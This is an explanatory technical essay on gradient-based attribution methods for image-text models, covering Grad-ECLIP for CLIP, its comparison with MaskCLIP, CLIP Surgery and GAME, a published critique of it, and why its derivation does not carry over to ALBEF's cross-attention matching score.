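# Attribution for Image-Text Models with Cross-Attention Fusion, such as ALBEF

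## How image-text models score a match, and what attribution tries to show

An image-text model is a neural network that takes an image and a text and computes a number, or score, for how well they match. Given a photograph of a dog jumping for a frisbee, it should score a caption about the dog above one about a cat on a sofa. People use these scores to search image collections with a sentence, to find a caption for a picture, and to classify images by comparing them with class names. However, the score alone does not show what it is based on. A high score for the dog photograph might depend on the dog, the frisbee or the lawn behind them.

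Attribution methods try to explain a model's output by giving each part of the input (a patch of the image, or a word) a number for how much it contributed. The patch numbers can be drawn over the image as a heat map. *Grad-ECLIP* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method of the same name for CLIP, a model that processes image and text separately and compares them only at the end. ALBEF, a model from Salesforce, mixes the two before it computes its final score, so a method designed for CLIP can't be applied to it unchanged.

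### Tokens and attention

Both models consist of transformers, a type of network that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, each a vector (a list of numbers) representing one piece of the input. In text, a token is a word or part of a word. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) makes tokens from an image by cutting it into square patches and applying a learned linear map to each patch. An image of $H$ by $W$ pixels yields $HW/P^2$ patches of $P$ by $P$ pixels, so a 256-by-256 image with 16-pixel patches becomes 256 tokens.

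The Vision Transformer (ViT) also has one class token, which doesn't correspond to any patch. This token starts from the same learned vector for every image and takes in information from the patches as it passes through the layers. Its final vector represents the whole image. The class token idea came from BERT, an earlier text model.

Tokens exchange information through attention. Each attention layer applies three learned linear maps to a token's vector and so produces a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much the first draws on the second, and the value vector is the content that passes across. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the formula is

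$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key vector. The softmax function turns each row of query-key scores into positive weights that sum to one. For a single token with query $q$, this comes to

$$o=\sum_i a_i v_i,\qquad a_i=\frac{\exp(q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_j \exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

Suppose the class token's scaled scores against three patches are 2, 1 and 0. The weights are then about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the output $o$ is a blend of the three value vectors in those proportions. The full table of weights, with a row for each query token and a column for each key token, is the attention map. If the weights were fixed, $o$ would be a linear sum of the value vectors, and credit would be easy to divide among the patches. But the weights are computed by exponentiating the scores, and they change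 whenever the queries or keys do.

A layer runs several attention operations, called heads, side by side. Each head has its own learned maps, and the layer joins their results. ViT-Base has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and its token vectors are 768 numbers long.

A layer adds to a token's vector and does not replace it. In the ViT, if $z_{\ell-1}$ denotes the vectors that enter layer $\ell$, the layer computes

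$$z'_\ell=\text{MSA}(\text{LN}(z_{\ell-1}))+z_{\ell-1},\qquad z_\ell=\text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z'_\ell))+z'_\ell$$

Here MSA is attention with several heads, MLP is a small network that processes each token separately, and LN is a normalisation step that keeps the numbers in a standard range. The terms after the plus signs are residual connections. Because of them, the class token's final vector equals its starting vector plus everything the attention and MLP steps added. This final vector can be split exactly into the starting vector and one contribution per layer, but the contributions are not independent, since each layer computes its addition from the running total so far.

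The attention described so far, in which all the tokens come from one sequence, is called self-attention. Vaswani and colleagues also needed the translated sentence to draw on the original, so in some layers they took the queries from the translation and the keys and values from the original. This is called cross-attention. ALBEF, unlike CLIP, uses cross-attention between text and images.

### CLIP

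Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP at OpenAI on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. It is a dual encoder: one network encodes the image, another encodes the text, and neither has any access to the other's input. The image encoder is a ViT in some versions and a convolutional network, an older design, in others. The text encoder is a transformer. In the ViT versions the image class token's final vector represents the picture, and the token that marks the end of the text plays the same part for the words. A linear projection takes each of these vectors into a shared space. If $F_I$ and $F_T$ are the two results, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

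$$S(I,T)=\frac{F_I\cdot F_T}{\|F_I\|\,\|F_T\|}$$

Each training batch of $N = 32{,}768$ true pairs also supplied $N^2-N$ wrong combinations. The training objective pushed the cosine up for the true pairs and down for the wrong ones.

Radford and colleagues used only a linear projection after each encoder. They noticed no difference in training efficiency between this and the non-linear network that some related systems use. With the text held fixed, $F_T$ is constant, so the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the image vector $F_I$, divided by that vector's length. An attribution method can therefore work entirely inside the image encoder and use the text only in the final comparison. To explain the words, it can work inside the text encoder and use the image only in the final comparison. Below, "single-stream attribution" refers to either approach.

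### ALBEF and its two scores

Because CLIP encodes image and text separately, it compares the text only with a single vector that summarises the picture, and never compares a word with a particular patch. Li, Selvaraju and colleagues (2021) argued in *Align before Fuse* that such models cannot capture the more complex relations between image and text needed for tasks like answering questions about a picture. Their model, ALBEF, keeps two separate encoders and adds a third network, the multimodal encoder, in which image and text mix. This makes ALBEF a fused encoder.

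The image encoder is a 12-layer ViT-B/16 (Base size, 16-pixel patches). It turns an image into a class vector $v_{\text{cls}}$ and one vector per patch. Li and colleagues pre-trained the model on 256-by-256 crops and raised the resolution to 384 by 384 for fine-tuning, so a fine-tuned ALBEF splits each image into 576 patches. The text encoder is a 6-layer transformer that outputs a class vector $w_{\text{cls}}$ and one vector per text token.

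Li and colleagues split BERT's 12 layers in half to build ALBEF's text encoder and multimodal encoder. The text encoder started with the weights of the first six layers. Salesforce's plain-language summary, *Align before Fuse (ALBEF)*, describes the multimodal encoder as the last six layers with cross-attention layers added.

Each of those six layers performs three steps in order:

1. Self-attention among the text tokens.
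2. Cross-attention, in which the text tokens provide the queries and the image vectors provide the keys and values.
3. A feed-forward step on each text token separately.

The image encoder's output vectors stay fixed, and all six fusion layers use the same set. Only the text vectors change from layer to layer. The text's class token starts with a summary of the sentence, and after six layers its vector depends on both the sentence and the image. A patch can affect that vector directly, when the class token attends to it, or indirectly through a word. For example, the token for "frisbee" can attend to the patch in one layer, and the class token can attend to "frisbee" in the next. From the second layer onward, the queries also contain image content that the text tokens took in earlier.

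ALBEF yields two scores for a pair, and they come from different places. The contrastive score (ITC, for image-text contrastive) comes from the two separate encoders, before any mixing:

$$s_{\text{itc}}=g_v(v_{\text{cls}})^{\top}g_w(w_{\text{cls}})$$

The linear maps $g_v$ and $g_w$ reduce the two class vectors to 256 dimensions each, and the results are normalised to unit length. The score has the same form as CLIP's.

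The matching score (ITM, for image-text matching) comes from the far end of the multimodal encoder. If $h_{\text{cls}}$ is the class token's final vector there, a single fully connected layer turns it into two numbers, one for "matched" and one for "not matched", and softmax converts them into probabilities:

$$p_{\text{itm}}=\text{softmax}(W h_{\text{cls}}+b)$$

The vector $h_{\text{cls}}$ belongs to the text sequence, and image information reaches it only through cross-attention. There is no separate image vector left to compare at this point.

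Li and colleagues also trained the two scores on different problems. The contrastive score had to pick out the true partner of an image or text from a large pool of recent examples. The matching score had to give a yes-or-no answer on individual pairs, and for the wrong pairs the training procedure favoured those that the contrastive score rated as similar, such as a caption with the right gist and a wrong detail. So the matching score had to learn distinctions on which the contrastive score tends to slip, and nobody should assume that the two rest on the same regions or words. (A third training task, filling in hidden words with the help of the image, shaped the multimodal encoder as well.)

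A search with ALBEF uses both the contrastive score and the matching score. The contrastive score takes little compute, because the encoders need to process each image or text only once. Li and colleagues used it to shortlist candidates, then ranked the shortlist by the matching score. On Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs, the fine-tuned model's average recall in finding the right image for a text was 90.95% with the contrastive score alone and 93.99% after the matching score was used to re-rank the top 128. An attribution therefore has to explain the matching score to show why one shortlisted picture ranked above another, and the contrastive score to show why a picture never reached the shortlist.

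### Heat maps and how to test them

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) argued in *Grad-CAM* that the reason for wanting explanations depends on how good the model is. When a model is weak, explanations help researchers find its failure modes. When it performs about as well as people, they help users decide how far to trust it, and when it surpasses people, they might help people learn from it. Most work on heat maps serves the first two purposes. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) showed a failure in which a standard classifier detected a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the heat map for "cow" highlighted a black sheep.

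Selvaraju and colleagues designed Grad-CAM for convolutional networks. A layer of such a network holds a stack of feature maps, which are grids that record how strongly some learned feature is present at each position. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of map $k$ at position $(i,j)$, and let $y^c$ be the network's score for class $c$ before the softmax. The method first computes the gradient of $y^c$ with respect to every $A^k_{ij}$, that is, how fast the score would change with a small change in that value. Averaging over the $Z$ positions gives one weight per feature map:

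$$\alpha^c_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The heat map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

$$L^c=\text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k\alpha^c_k A^k\right)$$

The ReLU function sets negative values to zero, so only positions that push the score up remain visible. The resulting map is coarse. For VGG, a widely used classifier of the time, it is a 14-by-14 grid that has to be stretched to the size of the picture. The method works with any output that has a gradient, not just a classifier's, and Li and colleagues (Selvaraju among them) later applied a version of it to ALBEF's cross-attention maps.

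Selvaraju and colleagues describe the weight $\alpha^c_k$ as a "partial linearization" of the network above the chosen layer. Grad-CAM treats everything between that layer and the score as if it were a weighted sum. The heat map explains the score fairly well when this is roughly true, but if the remaining layers are strongly non-linear, a gradient taken at one point can be a poor guide to how the score would change if a whole region of the image were removed.

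Attributions should be tested for faithfulness, the degree to which they reflect what the model used. A heat map that highlights the dog may match the viewer's expectations without being faithful. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises a car by the road beneath it. A correct explanation would highlight the road, but a test that compares heat maps with hand-drawn boxes around cars would give it a low score.

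Petsiuk and colleagues test a heat map by changing the picture. In the deletion version, the experimenter removes pixels in the heat map's order of importance, starting with the most important, runs the model again after each step, and plots the probability of the class against the fraction of pixels removed. If the map is faithful, the probability drops early and the area under the curve is small. The insertion version starts from a heavily blurred picture and restores the most important pixels first, so a faithful map gives a large area. The filler used for the missing pixels can itself affect the result. For example, a classifier may classify an oval region restored on a plain background as a balloon. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore used blur for insertion. For deletion they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can often infer what is in a small blurred area from its surroundings.

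Zhao and colleagues ran this test on CLIP in 100 steps of 0.5% of the pixels each, and tracked classification accuracy over many images instead of a single probability. Their method keeps the gradient weights of Grad-CAM but applies them to the value vectors of CLIP's last attention layer. They wrote that the method is "not directly applicable" to ALBEF. It assumes a linear relationship between the output of the last attention layer and the final embedding used to compute the score, but ALBEF has further attention layers after its encoders to fuse image and text. They left adapting the method to future work.

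## How Grad-ECLIP explains a CLIP score

Zhao and colleagues first presented Grad-ECLIP in *Gradient-based Visual Explanation for Transformer-based CLIP* (2024) and expanded it in their 2025 paper. The method uses one run of CLIP and one gradient calculation, and it returns either a heat map over the image or a number for each word. It took 0.0165 seconds per image on an RTX 3090 graphics card. Petsiuk and colleagues' RISE, which runs the model on many masked copies of the image, took 6.24 seconds.

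### From one score to a number per patch

The derivation starts from the score with both vectors scaled to unit length. The score is then a plain sum over channels, which are the individual numbers in a vector:

$$S=\sum_c F_T[c]\,F_I[c]$$

The text vector $F_T$ stays fixed. The image vector $F_I$ is a projection of the class token's final vector. Of the additions that make up this vector, Zhao and colleagues keep only those from the attention steps and leave out the feed-forward (MLP) steps. Let $o^{(t)}$ be what the class token receives from attention layer $t$, counting back from the last layer at $t=0$, and let $\text{LP}$ be the linear projection. Then

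$$F_I\approx\sum_t \text{LP}(o^{(t)}),\qquad S\approx\sum_t\sum_c F_T[c]\,\text{LP}(o^{(t)})[c]$$

The score is now a sum of partial scores, one per layer. To explain the image, Zhao and colleagues use only the last layer, so from here on $o$ means $o^{(0)}$.

Next they approximate the score as a weighted sum of the channels of $o$:

$$S\approx\sum_c w_c\,o_c$$

Grad-ECLIP sets the weights $w$ so that the gradient of this sum matches that of the real score $S$, by minimising $\|\partial S/\partial o-w\|^2$. The solution is $w_c=\partial S/\partial o_c$, so each channel's weight is the gradient of the score with respect to that channel.

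The last step uses the fact that $o$ is itself a blend of value vectors, $o=\sum_i a_i v_i$, where $a_i$ is the attention that the class token pays to patch $i$. Substituting this and swapping the order of the sums gives

$$S\approx\sum_c w_c\sum_i a_i v_{ic}=\sum_i a_i\,(w\cdot v_i)$$

Every patch now has a term of its own. The attribution is that term, with negative values set to zero:

$$H_i=\text{ReLU}\big(a_i\,(w\cdot v_i)\big)$$

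Suppose there are three patches, with attention weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and only two channels, with $w=(2,-1)$. If the value vectors are $(1,1)$, $(2,0)$ and $(0,3)$, the products $w\cdot v_i$ are 1, 4 and −3. Multiplying by the attention weights gives roughly 0.67, 0.98 and −0.27. The class token attends most to the first patch, but the second contributes more because its content raises the score more. The third patch lowers the score and stays blank on the heat map.

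The text enters this formula only through $w$. The score is linear in $F_T$, so $w$ is too, and so is the whole map before negative values are removed. The map for a phrase will therefore be close to the sum of the maps for its words whenever the text encoder gives the phrase a vector close to the sum of its words' vectors. On 60 images from MS COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, Zhao and colleagues compared the map for a phrase such as "young horse" with the maps for its two words. For matching adjective-noun phrases, the phrase map had an average cosine similarity of 0.975 with the sum of the word maps and 0.787 with their product. They inferred that CLIP breaks phrases into words and adds up the evidence, but the result may have more to do with the text encoder than with how CLIP processes the picture.

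Zhao and colleagues follow the same steps inside the text encoder to estimate how much each word contributes to the score. They keep the image vector fixed and add up the maps from the last eight layers.

### The approximations

The projection itself is linear, but CLIP normalises the class token's vector before projecting it and divides by the length of the result afterwards. The division has an odd consequence. Scaling $F_I$ up or down leaves the cosine unchanged, so the gradient of the cosine always satisfies

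$$\sum_c\frac{\partial S}{\partial F_I[c]}\,F_I[c]=0$$

Weighting the whole image vector by this gradient and summing gives zero whatever the score is, so the sum matches the score's slope but not its value. The patch terms can show which patches raise or lower the score, but they don't add up to it.

Leaving out the feed-forward steps is a bigger simplification. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman et al., 2023) splits CLIP's image vector into direct contributions from the model's components and finds that the last few attention layers matter a great deal, which gives some support to the focus on late attention layers. But *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) writes out the full sum, which includes a feed-forward term for every layer, and Zhao and colleagues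 drop those terms.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, measured how close each component's output is to the text vectors of the classes actually present in the picture. The feed-forward outputs were generally further away than the attention outputs, and the last one had a cosine of only 0.1231, well below that of the wrong classes. They concluded that these steps hurt the explanation. I don't think

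 that follows from the cosines alone. A component can have a low cosine with the right text and still move the score, and a feed-forward step also reworks what the attention layer has just brought in. The gradient recovers part of this, because it runs back from the full score through the last layer's feed-forward step.

The derivation also treats the attention weights as constant, but removing a patch from the image raises the other patches' weights, because softmax weights sum to one. It also changes their value vectors, because attention in earlier layers mixes information between patches. This mixing also means that a value vector in the last layer describes more than the patch at its position.

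For images, Zhao and colleagues got better results from the last layer alone than from all the layers, even though the derivation sums over layers and dropping some should make the approximation worse. They measured insertion minus deletion on MS COCO, where higher is better, using the model's success at retrieving the right image as the outcome. The last layer scored 0.033, the last four layers −0.044 and all twelve −0.147. They explain this by saying that the lower layers carry less meaning and add noise. Whatever the cause, the result makes it hard to credit the method's performance to the layer-by-layer sum it is derived from. For words, eight layers did best.

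Two further changes depart from CLIP as OpenAI built it. Grad-ECLIP runs the last attention layer with a single head covering all the channels, in place of the usual several. The split into patches doesn't require this. With heads $h=1,\dots,H$, each patch's term is just a sum over heads:

$$\sum_h a_i^{h}\,(w^{h}\cdot v_i^{h})$$

Gandelsman and colleagues write the attention output as a sum over heads and tokens in the same way. Zhao and colleagues chose to use a single head because it gave cleaner maps.

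Merging the heads also changes the attention weights considerably. In a ViT-Base model with 12 heads, the merged score for a patch equals the sum of the 12 heads' scores divided by $\sqrt{12}$. When the heads agree, the merged score is about 3.5 times as large as a single head's, so softmax puts nearly all the weight on a few patches. Merging also replaces the separate patterns of heads that disagree with a single pattern.

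The last change is to the weights $a_i$. Zhao and colleagues found the softmax weights so sparse that the heat map looked just like the raw attention map. They replaced these with "loosened" weights $\lambda_i$, which are the query-key similarities rescaled so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. In the three-patch example, similarities of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 1, 0.5 and 0. The attributions become 1, 2 and 0, so the second patch stands out more than before. The patch with the lowest similarity always gets an attribution of 0, whatever it contains.

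### MaskCLIP and CLIP Surgery

Two earlier methods also rely on comparing a patch's vector from late in the image encoder directly with the text. Zhou, Loy and Dai (2021), in *Extract Free Dense Labels from CLIP*, developed MaskCLIP to label the regions of an image, not to explain a score. They noticed that the linear layer $\mathcal{F}$ after CLIP's final attention step can move inside the sum:

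$$\mathcal{F}\Big(\sum_i a_i v_i\Big)=\sum_i a_i\,\mathcal{F}(v_i)$$

This step is exact. MaskCLIP then discards the queries, keys and attention weights and compares each $\mathcal{F}(v_i)$ with the text vector. The equation describes the convolutional version of CLIP, which ends in an attention layer. Zhou and colleagues also have to add the residual connection for the ViT version.

MaskCLIP and Grad-ECLIP are closely related. If the mapping from $o$ to the score were exactly linear, the gradient product $w\cdot v_i$ would equal $F_T\cdot\text{LP}(v_i)$, which is MaskCLIP's comparison before normalisation. Grad-ECLIP uses the gradient to approximate everything above the attention layer, while MaskCLIP applies the projection directly.

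Li, Wang and colleagues had a different starting point. They found that simple heat maps from CLIP tend to highlight the background instead of the named object, with spots of noise elsewhere. An empty text produced much the same spots, so these had little to do with the class. Their method, CLIP Surgery, makes three changes:

- It computes attention from the similarity between value vectors, in place of queries and keys, so that a patch draws mostly on patches with similar content.
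- It adds a second path through the later layers that skips the feed-forward steps, while the original path keeps running unchanged.
- It estimates which features are common to all the class names and removes them.

The heat map is then the similarity between each patch's vector on the new path and the text. CLIP Surgery therefore shares the assumption that late patch vectors are directly comparable with the text, and it alters the network more than Grad-ECLIP does. GAME, a general method for transformers, combines attention maps and gradients from all layers and doesn't need this assumption.

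### Deletion and insertion results

Zhao and colleagues compared the methods on MS COCO and on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard classification dataset. For ImageNet, the table gives average accuracy as pixels are removed or restored, using the true class name as the text. For MS COCO, it gives the average rate of retrieving the right image in first place under the same changes. Lower deletion values and higher insertion values are better. The differences are calculated from unrounded figures.

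| Method | ImageNet deletion | ImageNet insertion | Difference | COCO deletion | COCO insertion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAME | 0.336 | 0.361 | 0.025 | 0.171 | 0.154 | −0.017 |
| MaskCLIP | 0.285 | 0.334 | 0.049 | 0.132 | 0.142 | 0.010 |
| CLIP Surgery | 0.312 | 0.383 | 0.070 | 0.179 | 0.142 | −0.037 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 | 0.137 | 0.125 | 0.158 | 0.033 |
| Grad-ECLIP without $\lambda_i$ | 0.254 | 0.372 | 0.118 | 0.139 | 0.140 | 0.001 |

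On ImageNet, Grad-ECLIP's lead comes mostly from the deletion test, and CLIP Surgery nearly ties with it on insertion. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to CLIP Surgery giving nearly the same high value to the whole object, so its maps show where the object is but not which pixels matter most.

The bottom row comes closest to testing what the gradient adds over MaskCLIP's fixed projection. Without the loosened weights, Grad-ECLIP still beats MaskCLIP easily on ImageNet (0.118 against 0.049), but it falls slightly behind on MS COCO (0.001 against 0.010). So the method's advantage with long captions seems to depend on the loosened attention, the step with the least basis in the derivation.

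The results were closer when the task was to find the right caption for an image. MaskCLIP did slightly better than Grad-ECLIP on deletion (0.152 against 0.155) and GAME did slightly better on insertion (0.210 against 0.206), but neither difference was statistically significant. MaskCLIP and CLIP Surgery can't explain words, so the main competitor for word explanations was GAME. In image retrieval, Grad-ECLIP's word explanations did better than GAME's on deletion (0.100 against 0.108) and insertion (0.129 against 0.115).

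The very small p-values in Zhao and colleagues' significance tests overstate the certainty of the results. They paired the methods' results at each step of the deletion and insertion curves, but neighbouring steps use nearly the same images with nearly the same pixels missing, so they are far from independent. The size of the ImageNet gap is more convincing than its p-value.

They also ran a study in which 34 people guessed which of two captions CLIP would score higher. Accuracy was 67.6% without heat maps and 80.0% with them. The reported p-value of 0.032 corresponds to a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.066. This is modest evidence that the maps help people predict how CLIP ranks captions.

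Grad-ECLIP did less well in an outside comparison. In *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) joined four ImageNet pictures into one image and wrote captions naming one to four of the objects. They then measured how well each explanation linked the named objects to the right pictures. A random explanation would score 0.25. For one, two, three and four objects, Grad-ECLIP scored 0.68, 0.45, 0.33 and 0.28, and GAME scored 0.61, 0.43, 0.33 and 0.28. Much of this decline occurs because a single number per patch can't show which word the patch matched. Shapley values, which average a patch's effect over many masked versions of the input, also fell, from 0.70 to 0.37.

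Baniecki and colleagues also tested whether the score splits into separate contributions. They hid random sets of patches and words, ran CLIP on what remained, and checked whether the sum of the remaining attributions ranked these versions in the same order as the real scores. For the existing attribution methods, the rank correlation was only about 0.5. Grad-ECLIP's maps can be good at finding important pixels and still be a poor guide to how the score changes when several parts of the input change together.

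### Cui and Fan's critique

In May 2026 Cui and Fan argued that Grad-ECLIP is an older kind of method in a new form, and that its heat maps explain a different model from CLIP. The first argument rests on a short identity. Treat the class token's attention weights $a_i$ as free variables and hold the value vectors fixed. Since $o_c=\sum_j a_j v_{jc}$, a small change in $a_i$ changes $o_c$ at the rate $v_{ic}$. By the chain rule,

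$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial a_i}=\sum_c\frac{\partial S}{\partial o_c}\,\frac{\partial o_c}{\partial a_i}=\sum_c w_c\,v_{ic}=w\cdot v_i$$

The gradient with respect to an attention weight is the dot product of the output gradient and the value vector. This holds exactly even if the rest of the network is nonlinear. In the three-patch example, $w\cdot v_2=4$, so an extra 0.01 of attention to the second patch would raise the score by about 0.04.

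With softmax weights, Grad-ECLIP's attribution is an attention weight multiplied by its own gradient, a product that earlier attention-based methods also used. Cui and Fan built a version called Attention-ECLIP that computes this product with the loosened weights. In a ten-step deletion test, accuracy after the first step was 0.516 with Grad-ECLIP and 0.514 with Attention-ECLIP, and after the last step 0.075 and 0.074. They attributed the small differences to implementation and rounding.

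The identity undermines Zhao and colleagues' presentation of Grad-ECLIP as an alternative to methods based on attention maps. It doesn't affect how accurate the heat maps are, because both ways of computing them give the same numbers.

The second argument is more serious. Cui and Fan conclude that Grad-ECLIP explains a broken model but presents the result as an explanation of the original. They ran CLIP with a single head in the last image layer, as Grad-ECLIP does, on two images and their texts. The scores of the matched pairs fell from 29.10 to 17.55 and from 35.06 to 17.50, while the score of one mismatched pair rose from 16.26 to 22.53, above both matched pairs. On 10,000 images from ImageNet-V2, a newer test set for ImageNet classifiers, the change cut accuracy from 55.90% to 2.22%. Using a single head in the last eight text layers, as Grad-ECLIP does for words, cut it to 31.29%.

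The altered model is clearly broken, but it's less clear how much this damages the image heat maps. The layers below the last one are unchanged, so the last layer's queries, keys and value vectors are the same as in the original CLIP. The switch affects the softmax weights, which Grad-ECLIP replaces anyway, and the vector $o$ at which it takes the gradient. If the score were a linear function of $o$, the gradient would be the same at every $o$ and the switch would hardly matter. To the extent that the function isn't linear, the gradient reflects the altered model rather than the original CLIP. This reasoning doesn't apply to the word attributions, because a change eight layers down alters the inputs to every layer above it.

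The deletion results also count against the strongest version of the critique. Cui and Fan's own test started from an accuracy of 0.709, far higher than the altered model could plausibly reach, so they must have measured how deleting pixels affected the original CLIP. Although the maps come from an altered network, they highlight pixels that the original relies on.

Cui and Fan also object that the loosened weights can change the order of the patches. Their example has a query $q=(1,0)$ and keys $k_1=(0.8,0.6)$ and $k_2=(1.414,1.414)$. The dot products are 0.8 and 1.414, so softmax gives the second patch more weight. But the second key is twice as long as the first, so the cosines are 0.80 and 0.707. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, they become 1 and 0, which puts the first patch ahead. (Cui and Fan print 8.60 for the first patch, which looks like an error, since this rescaling can't produce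 a value above 1.) The reversal depends on using cosines. The formula in Zhao and colleagues' paper rescales the dot products, which would keep the original order.

The product $w\cdot v_i$ measures how much the score would gain from more attention to a patch, not how much attention the patch gets. Suppose a patch has a softmax weight of 0.001 and a product of 10. Its term in the derivation is 0.01, but a loosened weight of 0.4 raises it to 4. Cui and Fan therefore argue that Grad-ECLIP highlights the patches the model should attend to rather than those it does attend to. That is largely right for the last attention layer. But raw attention did much worse than Grad-ECLIP in the ImageNet test, with a difference of −0.134 against 0.137, so the last layer's attention is a poor guide to which pixels matter to CLIP as a whole.

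Zhao and colleagues don't appear to have replied. The simplest answer would be to keep all the heads and use the sum over heads given above. There is evidence that the underlying signal is still useful when all the heads are kept. *LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024) uses the gradient with respect to the attention weights as the explanation. It computes this gradient separately for each head in an unmodified network, then averages over heads and layers. By Cui and Fan's identity, this is closely related to Grad-ECLIP without the loosened weights. LeGrad did better than Grad-CAM and several methods based on attention maps in tests that hid parts of ImageNet pictures.

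Zhao and colleagues tried Grad-ECLIP with all the heads in place, and the maps highlighted some of the surroundings along with the named object. They preferred the cleaner maps from the single head, but they suggest that the separate heads help CLIP take in more context. If so, CLIP uses the surroundings too, and the cleaner maps leave them out.

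## Why the same derivation fails for ALBEF's matching score

Grad-ECLIP derives patch attributions from CLIP's score in five steps. It writes the score as a sum over the channels of the image vector, splits that vector into what each attention layer added, approximates the score as a weighted sum of the last attention output, divides this output among the patches, and treats the attention weights as constants. In ALBEF's multimodal encoder, which produces the matching score, some of these steps fail, and others hold but have a different meaning.

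### Following the derivation through ALBEF

The very end of ALBEF's computation is actually simpler than CLIP's. A softmax over two numbers depends only on the difference between them. Let $u$ be the final layer's weights for "matched" minus its weights for "not matched", and let $c$ be the difference between the two biases. Then

$$s=u\cdot h_{\text{cls}}+c,\qquad p_{\text{matched}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

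The log-odds $s$ is exactly linear in the class token's final vector $h_{\text{cls}}$, with no division by a vector length. It is also a better target for attribution than the probability, whose gradient equals $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of $s$. For a pair that ALBEF scores at 0.99, using the probability shrinks every attribution to about a hundredth of its size. The map for that pair looks the same, but its numbers can't be compared with those for a less certain pair.

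In CLIP's sum, $F_T$ depends only on the text and $F_I$ only on the image. In ALBEF's sum, $u$ is a learned vector that is the same for every pair, while $h_{\text{cls}}$ depends on both inputs. Keeping the caption fixed while explaining the image doesn't fix the vectors that represent its words, because those change with the image from the first fusion layer onward.

The second step splits the final vector into additions. In the multimodal encoder, each of the six layers makes three additions to the class token's vector, one each from self-attention, cross-attention and the feed-forward network. Of these 18 additions, only the six from cross-attention come directly from the patches. A patch can also affect the class token through a word that takes in the patch's content by cross-attention in one layer and passes it on by self-attention in a later one. There are 15 ways to choose those two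 layers, so ten words give 150 such routes, and chains of several words add more. A method that includes only direct routes leaves out most of the routes, although the count doesn't measure how much each one contributes.

CLIP's image encoder also has many routes from a patch to the class token, and Grad-ECLIP leaves out most of those too, but they all stay within the image. In ALBEF, a route can pass through a word, so we can't determine which patches mattered separately from which words did.

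Zhao and colleagues had the third step in mind when they wrote that their method doesn't apply to ALBEF. This step needs an attention output $o$ that has a nearly linear effect on the score. The first place to look for one is the last attention layer of the image encoder, which Grad-ECLIP uses in CLIP. But in ALBEF, six fusion layers lie between that output and the matching score. ALBEF also passes the final vectors of the class token and all the patches to cross-attention, 577 vectors for a fine-tuned model, whereas CLIP keeps only the class token's. The single $o$ of the derivation therefore becomes 577 outputs, each with its own gradient.

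The other candidate is the class token's output from the last cross-attention layer. Only normalisation, one feed-forward step and the final linear layer follow it, so its relation to the score may be about as close to linear as in CLIP. But the class token also attends to the image in the five earlier cross-attention layers.

The fourth step assigns the output to patches. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that everything a cross-attention block computes after its attention map has one row per text token. With ten text tokens and 577 image vectors, the attention map is a 10-by-577 table, but the output is ten vectors of 768 numbers, which can't be rearranged into an image grid. The paper concludes that such outputs are unsuitable for heat maps, and this is right for methods that need a grid of features. Grad-ECLIP avoids the problem within a single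 layer by writing the output as a sum, $o=\sum_i a_i v_i$, with one value vector $v_i per patch$. This works only for the layer whose output it breaks up. By the next layer, the contributions from different patches are already mixed together in each word's vector, and that layer's value vectors hold no record of which patches the word drew on before.

### Linear and additive are different properties

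It would be easy to put the failure down to ALBEF's score depending on combinations of image and text, as if CLIP's score could be shared out between the two. CLIP's can't be shared out either. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, call a model multimodally additive if its score for a text $t$ and an image $v$ has the form

$$f(t,v)=f_T(t)+f_V(v)$$

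In an additive model, each image adds the same amount to the score whatever the caption is. So for two images and their captions, the scores of the matched pairs must add up to the same total as those of the swapped pairs. *Debunking Grad-ECLIP* (Cui and Fan, 2026) gives the scores needed to test this. In the original CLIP, the matched pairs add up to 64.16 and the swapped pairs to 30.37, so CLIP is far from additive, as one would expect of a model whose score is a dot product.

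Hessel and Lee show that additive models are poor at predicting the sign of a dot product. They generated pairs of random vectors, labelled each pair by the sign of its dot product, and trained several classifiers. A linear model, which is additive, got 52.8% right, close to chance, while a small neural network got 99.0%. They then replaced the network's predictions with the closest additive ones: the average score of each text over all images, plus the average score of each image over all texts, minus the overall average. Accuracy fell to 53.8%. The same replacement cut the accuracy of LXMERT, a transformer that mixes image and text, from 70.3% to 40.5% on a set of questions about pictures, where always giving the most common answer gets 23.4%. So a fused encoder can depend heavily on interactions, but so can CLIP.

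For a fixed caption, CLIP's score is linear in the final image vector (though not in the pixels), apart from the division by length. ALBEF's matching score lacks this property. The product $xy$ is a simple example of such linearity, since it is linear in $x$ for a fixed $y$ even though it isn't a sum of a part for $x$ and a part for $y$. This linearity makes single-stream attribution reasonable for CLIP.

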